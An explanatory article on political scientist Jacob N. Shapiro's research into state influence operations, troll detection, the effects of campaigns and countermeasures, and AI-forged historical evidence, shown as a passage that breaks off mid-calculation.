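# Jacob N. Shapiro on influence operations and AI-enabled disinformation

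## Counting and detecting state influence campaigns, 2019 to 2024

Jacob N. Shapiro is a political scientist at Princeton University who studies political violence and, since about 2019, covert political campaigns on social media. Researchers call such campaigns influence operations, which are organised efforts to change what people in a target group believe or do, often by hiding who is speaking. Misinformation is false or misleading content, and it is called disinformation when the person spreading it means to deceive. An influence operation can use either or neither.

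Shapiro studied insurgency before he studied influence operations. After serving as a US Navy officer and earning a doctorate at Stanford, he joined the Princeton faculty in 2008 and, according to his Princeton biography, co-founded the Empirical Studies of Conflict Project (ESOC), a consortium of universities that studies politically motivated violence. In his papers on Iraq, he examined, for example, how mobile phones affected insurgent attacks and how civilian casualties affected people's willingness to inform on insurgents. *Small Wars, Big Data* (2018), written with Eli Berman and Joseph Felter, covers much of this research.

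According to Shapiro's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), Shapiro co-directed ESOC from 2009 to 2019 and has directed it since 2024. In 2022 and 2023 Shapiro was also special advisor for foreign malign influence at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

### What counts as a campaign

Much of the research available in 2019 concerned Russia, especially its interference in the 2016 US presidential election. In *Recent Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts*, Martin, Shapiro and Nedashkovskaya (2019) objected that many studies extrapolated from isolated Russian examples. With funding from Microsoft and the Bertelsmann Foundation, ESOC set out to list every campaign it could document under a single definition.

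The data in *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Martin and Shapiro, 2019) include only cases that meet three criteria for a "foreign influence effort". One state must act against another through the media, including social media. The action must have an identifiable political goal. The content must look as though people in the target country produced it, for instance because it comes from fake accounts, invented news organisations or trolls (operators who post under false identities) posing as citizens.

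Under this definition, an effort is deceptive if it misrepresents where its content comes from, whether or not the content is true. A state that hires people to pose as foreign voters and share accurate news stories is therefore running an influence effort. ESOC does not count propaganda, such as lies that a state broadcaster tells under its own name.

Project Lakhta, a Russian operation that began in 2014, passes all three tests. Alizadeh, Martin and Shapiro (2019) used it as their worked example in a slide deck also titled *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts*, drawing on a US indictment of September 2018. The project was foreign because Russian organisations, including the Internet Research Agency, a company that employed trolls, aimed it at the United States, the European Union and Ukraine. It was political because its stated goals for the United States included spreading distrust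 of candidates and the political system, and aggravating conflict between minorities and everyone else. It was deceptive because the operators created fictitious people across a range of platforms. Project Lakhta also tried to influence politics inside Russia, but that part does not count as foreign.

Martin and Shapiro excluded a 2016 campaign against NATO's operation in Estonia because it failed their third test. Pro-Kremlin and Russian state-funded media ran negative stories about the operation, many containing clear falsehoods, and the stories spread on social media. The campaign was foreign and political, but nobody had tried to make the stories look Estonian. Martin and Shapiro found more than 40 other operations that met some of the tests but failed at least one.

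Each entry in the dataset is a combination of attacker, target and political goal, so a large operation such as Project Lakhta can appear as several entries. The Russian campaign to polarise American politics is one entry, and the campaign to discredit conservative critics of President Trump is another. Counting this way lets researchers see how an attacking organisation divides its effort between goals, but it also affects every total that follows.

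To find cases, the coders read 463 news stories about influence efforts in 41 countries. They began with large outlets, most of them British or American, such as Reuters, the BBC and *The New York Times*, then moved to specialist sites, expert blogs, and papers from research groups at Oxford and New York University. They found 93 candidates, 53 of which qualified. A student assistant coded each case, a second student who had not worked on it checked the coding, and one of the authors reviewed it. Every case needed at least three sources.

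For each campaign, the coders recorded its dates, the organisations and people behind it, the platforms it used and the topics it discussed. They described its methods at three levels. Strategy is the overall method, such as defaming a person or persuading the average citizen to take one side of an issue. Approach is whether the operators amplify existing content, create new content or distort verifiable facts. Tactics are concrete actions, such as running bots or stealing documents. The coders did not try to separate those who ordered a campaign from those who carried it out, because public reporting rarely allows it. They also did not judge how heavily a campaign used each platform.

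By this coding, 65% of efforts in the 2019 data used defamation and 55% used persuasion. Only 15% tried to polarise, or push opinion towards the extremes, contrary to the common picture of these operations. That share fell to 11% after the 2020 update.

### The counts and their limits

The first release covered 53 foreign efforts against 24 countries from 2013 through 2018. Russia ran 72% of them, and 38% targeted the United States. *Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) raised the total to 76 foreign efforts, 64% of them Russian, and added 20 domestic ones, in which governments used the same methods on their own citizens.

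Because political parties everywhere try to look more popular than they are, ESOC counts a ruling party's domestic campaign only where the party can use state resources for its own ends. The coders judged this from Polity IV, a dataset that scores how democratic countries are. A campaign qualified if its country had an overall score of +5 or lower, or had both weak limits on the executive and restricted political competition. Cuba qualified, where the Communist Party is thought to pay a network of people to run sympathetic fake accounts. Mexico, a democracy, also qualified, because the Institutional Revolutionary Party ran social media campaigns for its candidates there from 2012 to 2018.

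Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt extended the data to early 2021 in *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (2023), which covers 78 foreign and 25 domestic efforts. By version 5, the team had catalogued 107 foreign efforts since 2011, with Russia, China and Iran the leading perpetrators, according to *Just How Influential Are Foreign Governments' Social Influence Campaigns?* (2024), from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA). Shapiro gave an update, without a new total, in an October 2025 talk. According to *Disinformation* (2025), a summary by the British security research centre CREST, 2018 was a peak year, and by 2023 only China and Russia were still starting new campaigns. Most other states had turned to targeting their own populations.

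These are counts of exposed campaigns. A campaign enters the data only if someone has found it, enough evidence connects it with a state or ruling party, and three sources document it. The data therefore omit well-hidden campaigns and those reported only by a single local newspaper in a language the coders could not read. Martin and colleagues describe their totals as a lower bound, but the data do not show how far above it the real number lies. For example, a count of 107 is consistent with 120 campaigns or with several hundred.

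The 2020 update added 23 foreign efforts, only three of which had begun in 2019. The other 20 were older campaigns that the first release, which contained 53, had missed. Twelve of the 20 rested on information that came out after late June 2019. Such delays cause any release to undercount campaigns from its most recent year, which could explain the low number of new efforts in 2019. Princeton SPIA's *Online Political Manipulation Efforts Persist in Russia, China, and the Middle East* (2020) relays another possible explanation, that international norms against these tactics are strong outside a few states.

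Russia's share also depends on who has been investigating, and where. On 1 August 2019 Facebook removed accounts that originated in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. From that announcement and later reporting, the coders identified seven foreign efforts, none of them Russian. The published percentages imply that about 49 of the 76 efforts in the 2020 release were Russian. Without the seven cases, the Russian share would be about 49 of 69, or 71%, so one company's investigation can account for nearly all of the apparent decline from 72% a year earlier to 64%.

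ESOC's definition of an entry may skew the result further. Journalists and prosecutors have studied Russian operations in the United States in great detail, so coders can distinguish many separate goals and enter each one. A thinly reported campaign by another state may yield a single entry even if it had as many goals. When the team reread its material on two Iranian campaigns in 2020, it found two goals it had missed.

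Meta, which owns Facebook, instead counts the networks of accounts it has taken down. Its *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) lists 39 networks from Russia, 30 from Iran and 11 from China since 2017. Russia leads in both counts, but by a much smaller margin in Meta's. Their agreement on first place is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two counts are not independent. Facebook's account removals had substantiated 60% of the cases that ESOC found it had missed in 2019. Twitter and Facebook may also be over-represented among the platforms in the data because both released a lot of information about the operations they found.

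Even so, Russia may well run the most campaigns, and the variety of its targets, from Finland to Madagascar, is consistent with that. To measure its share properly, though, researchers would have to search equally hard for campaigns from every country. A project that Shapiro began in 2024 with colleagues at Cardiff and Columbia partly does this. They planned to examine that year's elections in more than 100 countries, including those where no campaign had been found, and to collect posts in real time, before platforms deleted them.

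### Detecting campaigns from their content

Software that recognises campaign posts would let researchers search for operations that nobody has yet exposed. In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (*Science Advances*, 2020), Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues tested whether posts alone contain enough information to do this. They built classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new items into categories, in this case trolls and ordinary users.

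The examples came from public releases of known campaigns. GlobalSpec's *Machine learning can hinder foreign influence campaigns in social media, study shows* describes them as 7.2 million posts from late 2015 through 2019 by about 8,000 accounts belonging to Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan trolls. For each post, the researchers computed features that a person could read and check, such as when it appeared, its word count, and whether it linked to a news site. Other features described how the post related to what else people were sharing at the time. The classifier did not need private information such as login records, which only the platforms hold.

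Such features plausibly work because this kind of trolling is office work. Employees of the Internet Research Agency reportedly received subjects to write about each day and worked in groups, with the best writers of English higher in the hierarchy. People who follow the same instructions and write on the same topics during the same hours leave patterns that unconnected users would not.

Alizadeh and colleagues trained and tested a new classifier for every month of each campaign. They compared the trolls with two samples of real users, one of Americans in general and one of Americans who post about politics. The second comparison is harder because those users discuss the same subjects as the trolls. The team set five prediction tasks, including recognising a campaign from one month to the next and identifying accounts that had not been used in training. The features performed well across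 months, countries, platforms and tasks.

In *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, a *Washington Post* article of October 2020, Alizadeh, Buntain and Shapiro reported that no stable set of characteristics distinguished all campaigns. Troll content almost always differed from ordinary content, but the differences changed with the campaign and the month. A classifier therefore needs regular retraining on recent activity that someone has already traced to the campaign, a limit the researchers stressed in a summary from Princeton SPIA (2020). The method can find further accounts and later activity from a known campaign, but it is much less suited to finding a campaign with no known examples, so the count still depends on which campaigns have been exposed.

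Alizadeh and Shapiro returned to the shortage of examples in a 2023 conference paper, *Few-Shot Information Operation Detection Using Active Learning Approach*. Few-shot methods learn from a small number of labelled cases. In active learning, the program selects the unlabelled cases whose labels would improve it most, and a person labels them. Shapiro also lists a 2026 patent, joint with Alizadeh, on predicting social media influence operations with machine learning.

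Even a good classifier can flag more ordinary users than trolls when trolls are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are trolls. A classifier that catches 90% of the trolls and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 900 trolls and 9,990 ordinary users. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be trolls, and suspending every flagged account would silence about eleven ordinary users for every troll.

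The usual test score can hide this. Researchers often report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that really are trolls) with recall (the share of trolls that the classifier catches). With correct flags *TP*, wrong flags *FP* and missed trolls *FN*, the formula is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

In a test on 1,000 trolls and 1,000 ordinary users, the hypothetical classifier correctly flags 900 trolls, misses 100, and wrongly flags 10 ordinary users, for an F1 of 0.94. On the whole platform, its F1 is 0.15 with the same error rates. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the flags there to be right.

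A second source of evidence can help separate trolls from ordinary users. If another check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the accounts flagged by both would include 810 trolls and about 100 ordinary users. Real checks tend to share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. On these figures, a content classifier is still better suited to listing accounts for investigators than to removing them automatically. The figures also explain part of the appeal of combining content with other signals, as later research has done.

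### Trolls that write with AI

The trolls in the 2020 study wrote before chatbots were widely available. Campaigns have since started using generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) describes five campaigns that had used the company's models, including the Russian operation Doppelganger and the Chinese operation Spamouflage. The same year, Meta reported on a campaign that appeared to use AI tools to write and translate its posts.

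Some of the 2020 features should still work against campaigns that use language models. A model can rephrase a message many times, but the campaign still chooses the message, the links and when to post, and these choices serve a political goal that ordinary users do not share. Features that depend on the writing itself are more vulnerable, because a model can easily vary word counts and remove the awkward English of someone writing in a second language. Monthly retraining would help here too, if investigators keep finding new examples to train on.

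One response has been to rely less on wording. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (2023) proposes detecting state-sponsored trolls by their behavior. It tests the method on Twitter accounts that discussed the 2020 US election, where most of the trolls it uncovered belonged to campaigns linked to Iran, Cuba and Uganda. Those accounts, too, were active before chatbots became widespread, so the test supports the method against several countries' trolls but cannot show how well it works against AI-assisted ones.

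Another 2023 paper, *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, deals with a related weakness, the tendency of a detector to memorise the campaign it was trained on. If a campaign runs its own fake news site, links to that site identify it perfectly and are useless against the next campaign. For each web domain *i*, the researchers compute

γ*ᵢ* = (share of the operation's links that go to *i*) / (share of ordinary users' links that go to *i*).

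They then discard every domain whose γ exceeds a chosen limit. In a hypothetical example, a site that receives 2% of the trolls' links and 0.1% of everybody else's has a γ of 20, so a limit of 10 would remove it. The remaining sites are ones that both groups link to, though at different rates. Because this signal lies in the choice of links, an operator does not automatically erase it by using a language model to write the text.

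*Aletheia* (2025) adds network structure to the linguistic features used in earlier work. It represents each campaign, drawn from several countries on Reddit and X, as a graph of accounts and their connections, and trains a neural network on the shape of the graph together with linguistic features. The F1 score improves by 3.7% over earlier classification based on interactions between accounts. This modest gain comes from the combination, so it does not show how much the wording contributes. *Aletheia* also tries to predict which connections troll accounts will form next, which could give investigators some warning of where a campaign is heading.

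Behavioural signals may also become unreliable. The contractor Two Six Technologies, which trains its own models to find such accounts, reports in *More Sophistication, Less Slop* that Russian and Chinese operators now make their accounts act more like people, partly to escape automated detection. They use AI for images and for translation into new languages, rather than simply flooding platforms with generated text. This is a company blog post about the company's own method, so it deserves less weight than a published test. If the report is right, though, operators are adapting the signals that researchers turned to when wording became unreliable. Testing the 2020 features directly would require training a classifier on posts from human-run trolls and scoring it on AI-written posts from a known campaign, with ordinary users present in realistic numbers.

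## What influence campaigns achieve and what stops them, 2020 to 2025

Counting campaigns does not show whether any of them changed what people believed or did. By 2021 ESOC had reviewed the research on that question and on countermeasures, steps meant to reduce an operation's reach or effect, such as removing accounts, labelling posts or fact-checking. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, sponsored both reviews through its Partnership for Countering Influence Operations. Shapiro, Thompson and Wanless (2020) disclosed in *Research Collaboration on Influence Operations Between Industry and Academia* that the partnership's funders included Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, though it gave donors no say over findings.

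### What the studies of effects found

*Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarises the first review, for which Laura Courchesne, Isra Thange and Shapiro examined 82 studies published between 1995 and 2020. To qualify, a study had to examine a specific population that an operation had targeted, compare the beliefs or behaviour of people who did and did not receive the message, and meet minimum statistical standards.

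Some 74% of the 82 studies dealt with newspapers, radio, television and similar media, and only 21 with social media. The clearest results came from audiences that had followed a broadcaster or newspaper for four to thirty years. In Ukraine, for instance, people with repeated exposure to Russian-supported television appeared more likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates. Studies of social media found shifts in political beliefs, xenophobia and doubts about vaccines, but only over days. No study measured effects over weeks or months, the period in which governments and platforms usually try to protect an election.

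These findings don't apply well to the campaigns in ESOC's dataset, because some of the best evidence in the review comes from open state broadcasting, which the dataset leaves out. The review found only one study of foreign governments using social media to sway voters in a democracy. That study, of American Twitter users in late 2017, found that Russian trolls had no effect on users' beliefs.

*Mass media, propaganda, and social influence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recodes the same 82 studies and also finds that influence operations can work, but that their effects are small and publication bias may have inflated them. Only three of the studies reported that an operation had backfired, and only among some of the people it reached.

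### Russian trolls and the 2016 election

Studies are scarce partly because effects are hard to isolate. People choose whom they follow, so those who receive a campaign's posts differ from those who do not. The platforms hold the records of who saw what, and the figures they release mostly describe attention. Twitter reported 288 million views of Russian posts between September and mid-November 2016 and 1.4 million likes, retweets, replies and similar interactions. But a person can share a post because they already agree with it, and neither number measures how many votes changed.

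Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, came closer to an answer by linking survey responses to Twitter timelines. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and used Twitter's published lists to identify those from Russian trolls.

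One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts.

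The Republican skew shows why a simple comparison would mislead. Even if the posts had no effect at all, a survey taken after the election would show that people with more of them voted more often for Trump. Eady and colleagues therefore compared each person with the same person months earlier. In simplified form, their model is

change*ᵢ* = *a* + *b* × ln(*Eᵢ* + 1) + error*ᵢ*,

where *Eᵢ* is the number of Russian posts in person *i*'s timeline. The logarithm stops a few very heavily exposed people from dominating the estimate. For votes, the change is +1 if someone who preferred Clinton in April voted for Trump, −1 for the reverse and 0 otherwise. A campaign that moved people towards Trump should produce a positive *b*.

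The researchers found no meaningful relationship with voting, people's positions on eight issues, their ideology, or how far apart they thought the candidates stood. The estimates for voting were close to zero and slightly negative. A null result can mean that a study is too small, so they tested how large a relationship their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 attitude outcomes, they could rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size usually considered small.

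For votes, the central estimate was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. A rough calculation suggests that even a rise of 0.78 points would not have changed the election result. The respondents were all Twitter users, and only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the posts affected nobody else, that rise comes to about 0.16 points across the electorate, which would move the margin by about 0.33 points if all those votes came directly from Clinton. That is more than Trump's lead in Michigan (about 0.23 points) but less than half his lead in Pennsylvania (about 0.72) or Wisconsin (0.77), and he would still have won the election without Michigan. The calculation assumes that the three states resembled the rest of the country.

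Comparing people with their earlier selves controls for stable traits but not for anything else that changed during the campaign, so Eady and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect. They could tell which posts entered a user's timeline but not which ones the user read, and they relied on Twitter to identify the trolls. Project Lakhta had also been running since 2014, so the baseline already included any effect it had before April 2016.

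The study covers only Twitter posts, so it cannot rule out effects on Facebook or from the release of hacked documents. The researchers also raise the possibility that the campaign may have done most of its damage indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had worked. Still, the evidence weighs heavily against the idea that Russian tweets swung the election. Most of the tweets reached the people who least needed persuading. Shapiro and colleagues found something similar for search engines in a 2024 *Science Advances* paper. Visits to unreliable sites from web search are mostly navigational, meaning that people were searching for a site they already had in mind.

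### What researchers had tested against influence operations

The second review, *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures*, covers research on which countermeasures work. Courchesne, Ilhardt and Shapiro (2021) published it in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They assembled 223 studies going back to 1972, starting from keyword searches and an earlier ESOC bibliography, then following citations backwards and forwards for two rounds. To be included, a study had to compare people who received a countermeasure with people who did not, measure a clear outcome in a defined population, bear on real-world behaviour, and describe its methods well enough for a reader to judge them.

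Three-quarters of the studies tested what the review calls disinformation disclosure, which means telling people that a claim they have encountered is false. This includes most fact-checking. Thirty percent tested labels on content and 11% tested lessons in spotting falsehoods, with some studies covering more than one measure. One study examined limits on sharing and one examined tools for reporting content. None examined account removal, although the search terms included "deplatforming", "account removal" and "shadow ban". No study tested a measure aimed at the people who run the operations.

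Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021) summarise the same 223 studies for policymakers in *Measuring the Efficacy of Influence Operations Countermeasures*. They list further gaps in the research, including on sanctions, indictments, changes to recommendation algorithms and limits on targeted advertising. They also found no test of redirection, in which a platform invites users to click through to an authoritative source, although it was the most common product feature platforms were using against influence operations.

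Studies generally supported fact-checking, and 133 of those that tested disclosure or labels indicated that these reduced false beliefs. Most attempts to reproduce the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to correct, failed. Corrections do not work completely, however, since a false claim can still affect how people interpret events after they accept that it is untrue. One experiment also found that vague warnings made viewers doubt both real and fake video clips.

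The outcomes these studies measured limit what a government or platform can conclude from them. About 42% of the studies measured beliefs, 27% what people said they intended to do, and 23% factual knowledge. Only 6% measured behaviour offline and 2% behaviour online. Beliefs can change without a matching change in behaviour. Two of the studies found that fact-checking a politician's false claims reduced belief in the claims but not support for the politician. In another, people who watched fact-checking videos got better at judging headlines but kept sharing unreliable sources on Twitter.

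The settings were also mostly artificial. Of 56 studies that dealt directly with social media, 52 used a simulated feed or showed people content formatted as a post. At least 106 of the 223 studies used American subjects, and 72 recruited from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Fact-checking therefore has strong support as a way to correct a belief in the short run, but much weaker support as a way to stop a campaign. The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) still described research gaps as pervasive and fact-checking as the best-understood measure.

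### Removing accounts after January 6

Shapiro studied removals, a neglected subject, with Cody Buntain, Martin Innes and Tamar Mitts in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (2023). After Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts and Facebook removed over 20,000 groups and pages. The researchers examined what happened on other sites after this deplatforming, the banning of people or groups from a platform. Those removed were mostly domestic users, not covert agents of a foreign state, so the case tests a countermeasure rather than the effect of an influence operation.

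The team used a 10% sample of all tweets from September 2020 to May 2021, about 10.6 billion, together with 279 million Reddit submissions and Google search data. For each day they counted links to Gab, Parler and BitChute, three sites that advertised themselves as free of censorship. They then fitted an interrupted time series, a model that looks for a break in a trend at a known date:

ln(*sₜ* + 1) = controls + *β*₄*Eₜ* + *β*₅*Tₜ* + *β*₆*dₜ*.

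Here *sₜ* is the number of links to one of the sites on day *t*. *E* marks the days from 6 to 12 January, when the bans were under way. *T* marks the period after the bans, and *d* counts the days since. *β*₅ therefore measures an immediate jump, and *β*₆ measures a gradual change. The controls are the total number of links, the previous day's links to the site, and news coverage of it.

Buntain and colleagues estimated that links to Gab on Twitter jumped by about 52%, with the controls held fixed (*β*₅ = 0.418). The drift was −0.0033 a day, which would take about four months to cancel the jump. On Reddit, links to Gab jumped and then kept rising. Links to Parler fell by about 41% on Twitter, but Amazon had stopped hosting Parler on 10 January, so there was soon no working site to link to.

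Activity on Gab itself followed the same pattern. In a sample of 17.5 million posts, the daily number rose from about 58,000 in the month before the attack to 129,000 in the month after, then fell to about 74,000 by April. Hate speech on Gab also increased, but the researchers had only aggregate data, so they could not tell whether existing users had become more hateful or hateful users had arrived from elsewhere.

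The evidence on hate speech on Twitter is less clear than later citations suggest. According to the study's abstract, toxic language rose briefly and then returned to normal, but according to its introduction, hate speech was 10–15% above the December level in the two months after the initial spike. Shapiro later co-wrote a paper that cites the study as finding a 10–15% decrease. The study is better evidence of growth on Gab than of an improvement on Twitter.

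Buntain and colleagues also do not show that the bans caused the growth. The attack, the news coverage and Trump's own complaints about moderation all came within days of each other, and the researchers explicitly decline to separate their effects. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence on Twitter. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, they followed a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that misinformation reached fewer people after the bans.

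Both results can be true if some of the activity moved. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* uses panels covering 112,705 people and finds that Gab and Rumble, a video site, prospered while Parler was offline. How much this matters depends on how much of the audience moves. The British far-right group Britain First had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before its removal and about 12,000 on Gab afterwards, according to research that Buntain and colleagues cite. A ban can greatly reduce a group's reach while leaving its most committed followers together on a platform with fewer rules.

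A milder measure may avoid some of that displacement. In 2019 YouTube stopped recommending videos it considered potentially harmful but left them on the site. Earlier work by Buntain found that engagement with such videos then fell on Twitter and Reddit as well.

### Lifting a ban on YouTube

In December 2020, YouTube announced that it would remove false claims of widespread fraud in that year's presidential election. On 2 June 2023, *YouTube does an about-face on election denial videos* (Love, 2023) reported that the company would stop removing them. Journalists and experts expected a large increase in such material. Pisharody, Norton and colleagues, including Shapiro, tested that prediction in *Changes in YouTube's Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact* (2025).

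To find election denial, coders read 425 articles and posts and picked out phrases that only people alleging fraud would normally use, such as "falsified voter registration" rather than "voter registration". The team then tracked 11 outcomes on YouTube, Facebook, Telegram and Google, including the number of matching videos, the number of channels posting them, activity in 90 far-right and conspiracy groups on Telegram, and how often people searched for the phrases.

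For most of the daily counts, Pisharody and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. It fits one curve to the days before the change and another to the days after, then measures the gap between them on the date of the change. They reasoned that little else about American politics should have changed between 1 and 3 June. For searches, which Google reports weekly, they built a forecast from unrelated search terms and compared it with actual searches.

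None of the 11 outcomes showed a statistically significant increase. The estimate for YouTube was 46 fewer matching videos a day, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a sample of 766,168 Facebook posts, 0.081% contained a denial phrase, and that share did not detectably change. The only significant result was a slight decrease in discussion of election conspiracies in the Telegram groups, continuing a decline that had begun before June.

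The phrase "little detectable" in the title is apt because some of the estimates are imprecise. YouTube searches for election denial were 25% above the forecast, with a 95% interval from 17% below to 155% above, so the data are consistent with a doubling. The researchers also collected at most five pages of results for each video search, which could hide growth in the most popular phrases, and they could not see private groups. Because several kinds of data agree, a large, sudden increase is unlikely, but the researchers could have missed a moderate one in one place.

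The design also measures only a jump around one date, and people who have spent two years building an audience elsewhere may return slowly or not at all. Pisharody and colleagues suggest that this is one reason they found so little, along with a lack of unmet demand. YouTube had changed its rule about content, but some of the most likely producers may still have been unable to use their old channels. According to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, YouTube did not say until September 2025 that it would let creators it had banned under its election and COVID-19 policies return.

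The result suggests that a platform can sometimes relax a ban without immediately undoing whatever the ban achieved. It does not show that the original ban was pointless, because lifting a ban after its targets have moved away is different from never imposing it.

### Shared data and the dispute over "misinformation"

None of the 223 countermeasure studies used data supplied by a social media company. Courchesne and colleagues wanted regulators to make platforms disclose when and where they change their systems, if necessary in a secure setting. Without those details, researchers cannot tell which users a new policy affected. When a platform removes an account, it often removes the account's posts from the research data too, so researchers usually need to have been tracking the account beforehand to study its removal. The January 6 study's Facebook data, for example, omitted any account taken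 down before the team searched.

This is a reason to collect data continuously instead of starting again for each project, but few university teams can afford continuous collection. In 2022 Shapiro and Alicia Wanless of the Carnegie Endowment published *A CERN Model for Studying the Information Environment*. The title refers to the European physics laboratory, where many countries pay for equipment that none of their universities could build alone. The information environment is the people, platforms, media and content through which a society gets and exchanges information. Shapiro has been faculty director of Princeton's Accelerator Initiative since 2023, and returned to the problem of measurement in 2025 with *Instrumenting the Online Information Environment*, an article in *The ANNALS of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*.

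The comparison with physics is limited because CERN controls its own detectors, while most of the records social scientists need belong to companies that can withdraw them. A legal right of access may not solve this problem by itself. In 2023, Shapiro and Jen Rosiere Reynolds wrote in *Lawfare* about the "puzzling non-use" of data access provisions connected with NetzDG, Germany's law on social media content.

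Shapiro has also disputed what the field should study. In September 2024 Shapiro and Sean Norton, a co-author of the YouTube paper, published the essay "Why Scholars Should Stop Studying 'Misinformation'" in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. Some of Shapiro's earlier work is consistent with that position. ESOC's dataset includes campaigns whether or not their content is true, and a researcher who looks only for falsehoods will miss some of them. The studies of fact-checked politicians also found that beliefs about a particular false claim do not reliably predict behaviour.

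Other parts of the evidence are hard to describe without the concept of misinformation. Researchers studying fact-checking have to decide which claims are false, and McCabe and colleagues needed a measure of misinformation to show that its reach on Twitter had fallen. Researchers can reduce the vagueness by stating exactly what they count, as in the YouTube study's list of phrases. Even that list could not distinguish a video alleging fraud from a news report quoting the allegation.

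## Shapiro's warnings about AI-made evidence, 2024 to 2026

Most of Shapiro's earlier research on influence operations examined who posted messages, who saw them and whether they changed anyone's mind. In January 2024 he warned in *The New York Times* of a different danger, that generative AI would let people forge the evidence on which political arguments rest. He wrote the essay with Chris Mattmann, who directed a data science group at the University of Southern California.

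### Why the past may be easier to fake

*AI is Coming for the Past, too* (Shapiro and Mattmann, 2024) starts from the expectation that societies will identify deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, and keep a shared understanding of current events. Shapiro and Mattmann see many reasons for this optimism, even though deepfakes can already imitate politicians well enough to start a scandal. One safeguard is the watermark, an imperceptible signal added to a file so that others can trace its origin. New photographs and recordings can carry a watermark from the moment they are created.

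Shapiro and Mattmann expect that once watermarks are common, people will learn to distrust anything without one. That would cast doubt on almost everything made before then, because older material has no watermark. AI is also making near-perfect forgeries cheap to produce. Someone could support a false claim with a fake photograph of a historical figure in a compromising situation, an altered story in an old newspaper, or a property deed with a different name on it.

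The argument combines the danger of forgery, which works on people who still trust old documents, with the danger that genuine documents will be dismissed as fake, which works on people who have stopped trusting them. If everyone distrusted unmarked files equally, a forged photograph from the 1930s would convince no more people than a real one. Both dangers can grow together if people accept the documents that suit them and reject the rest. The 2024 essay does not develop this point, but selective consumption of information is central to Shapiro's next essay on the subject.

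Forgers achieved a good deal without AI. In October 1924, four days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* published a letter supposedly from Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Communist International in Moscow. It urged British communists to mobilise support for normal relations with the Soviet Union. The scandal may have cost Labour the election, although the party won about a million more votes than it had the year before, and such effects are hard to measure. Some people doubted the letter at the time, but it took until the 1990s for an official investigation to conclude that White Russians, who opposed the Soviet government, had most likely produced it. Nobody has proved its origin.

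The forger needed a plausible text, a newspaper willing to print it, and a few days in which nobody could establish whether it was genuine. AI mainly makes the text easier to produce. People may also keep using a forgery after it is exposed. Critics had discredited the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the supposed minutes of a Jewish conspiracy, by August 1921, but the Nazis still used it in their propaganda, and Hamas cited it in its 1988 founding covenant.

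### An archive that can check documents

Shapiro and Mattmann want AI companies to store watermarked and time-stamped versions of newspaper archives and other primary documents. These companies already have something close to a copy of the digitised historical record, because they indexed much of the world's digital media to train their models. To check a document, someone would compare its hash, a short code computed from the file, with the one on record. Technology companies already use hashes to screen for known terrorist content through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

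Copyright is an obvious obstacle, and it prevented Google from making its scans of millions of library books as widely searchable as it had intended. Shapiro and Mattmann think many of these problems would not arise here, because the archive could serve its purpose without opening its contents to the public. They also say the companies have a commercial motive, because models trained on AI-generated data can deteriorate, which makes a clean record of human work valuable. That motive is probably weaker now that developers deliberately train on selected AI-made data.

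Suppose that in 2026 the archive records a library's scan of a 1931 newspaper page by storing the file's hash, *h*(*F*), with the date. In 2030 a campaign posts what looks like the same page, with a court report saying that a candidate's grandfather was convicted of fraud. A journalist computes the posted file's hash, *h*(*F′*). If the hashes matched, the posted file would almost certainly be the one recorded in 2026. They differ, so the journalist asks to see the original scan and finds that the court report names another man.

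In this example the journalist exposes the forgery by reading the original, and the hash mismatch adds very little. An exact hash changes completely when any part of a file changes. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. A new scan, crop or screenshot of the genuine page would therefore fail the test just as the forgery does. Somebody has to look at the original, which brings back part of the copyright problem.

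A similarity-based hash tolerates small changes. One simple kind reduces an image to 64 bits that describe its pattern of light and dark, and counts two images as a match if, say, no more than 10 bits differ. If the bits of unrelated images were random, the chance of a false match would be

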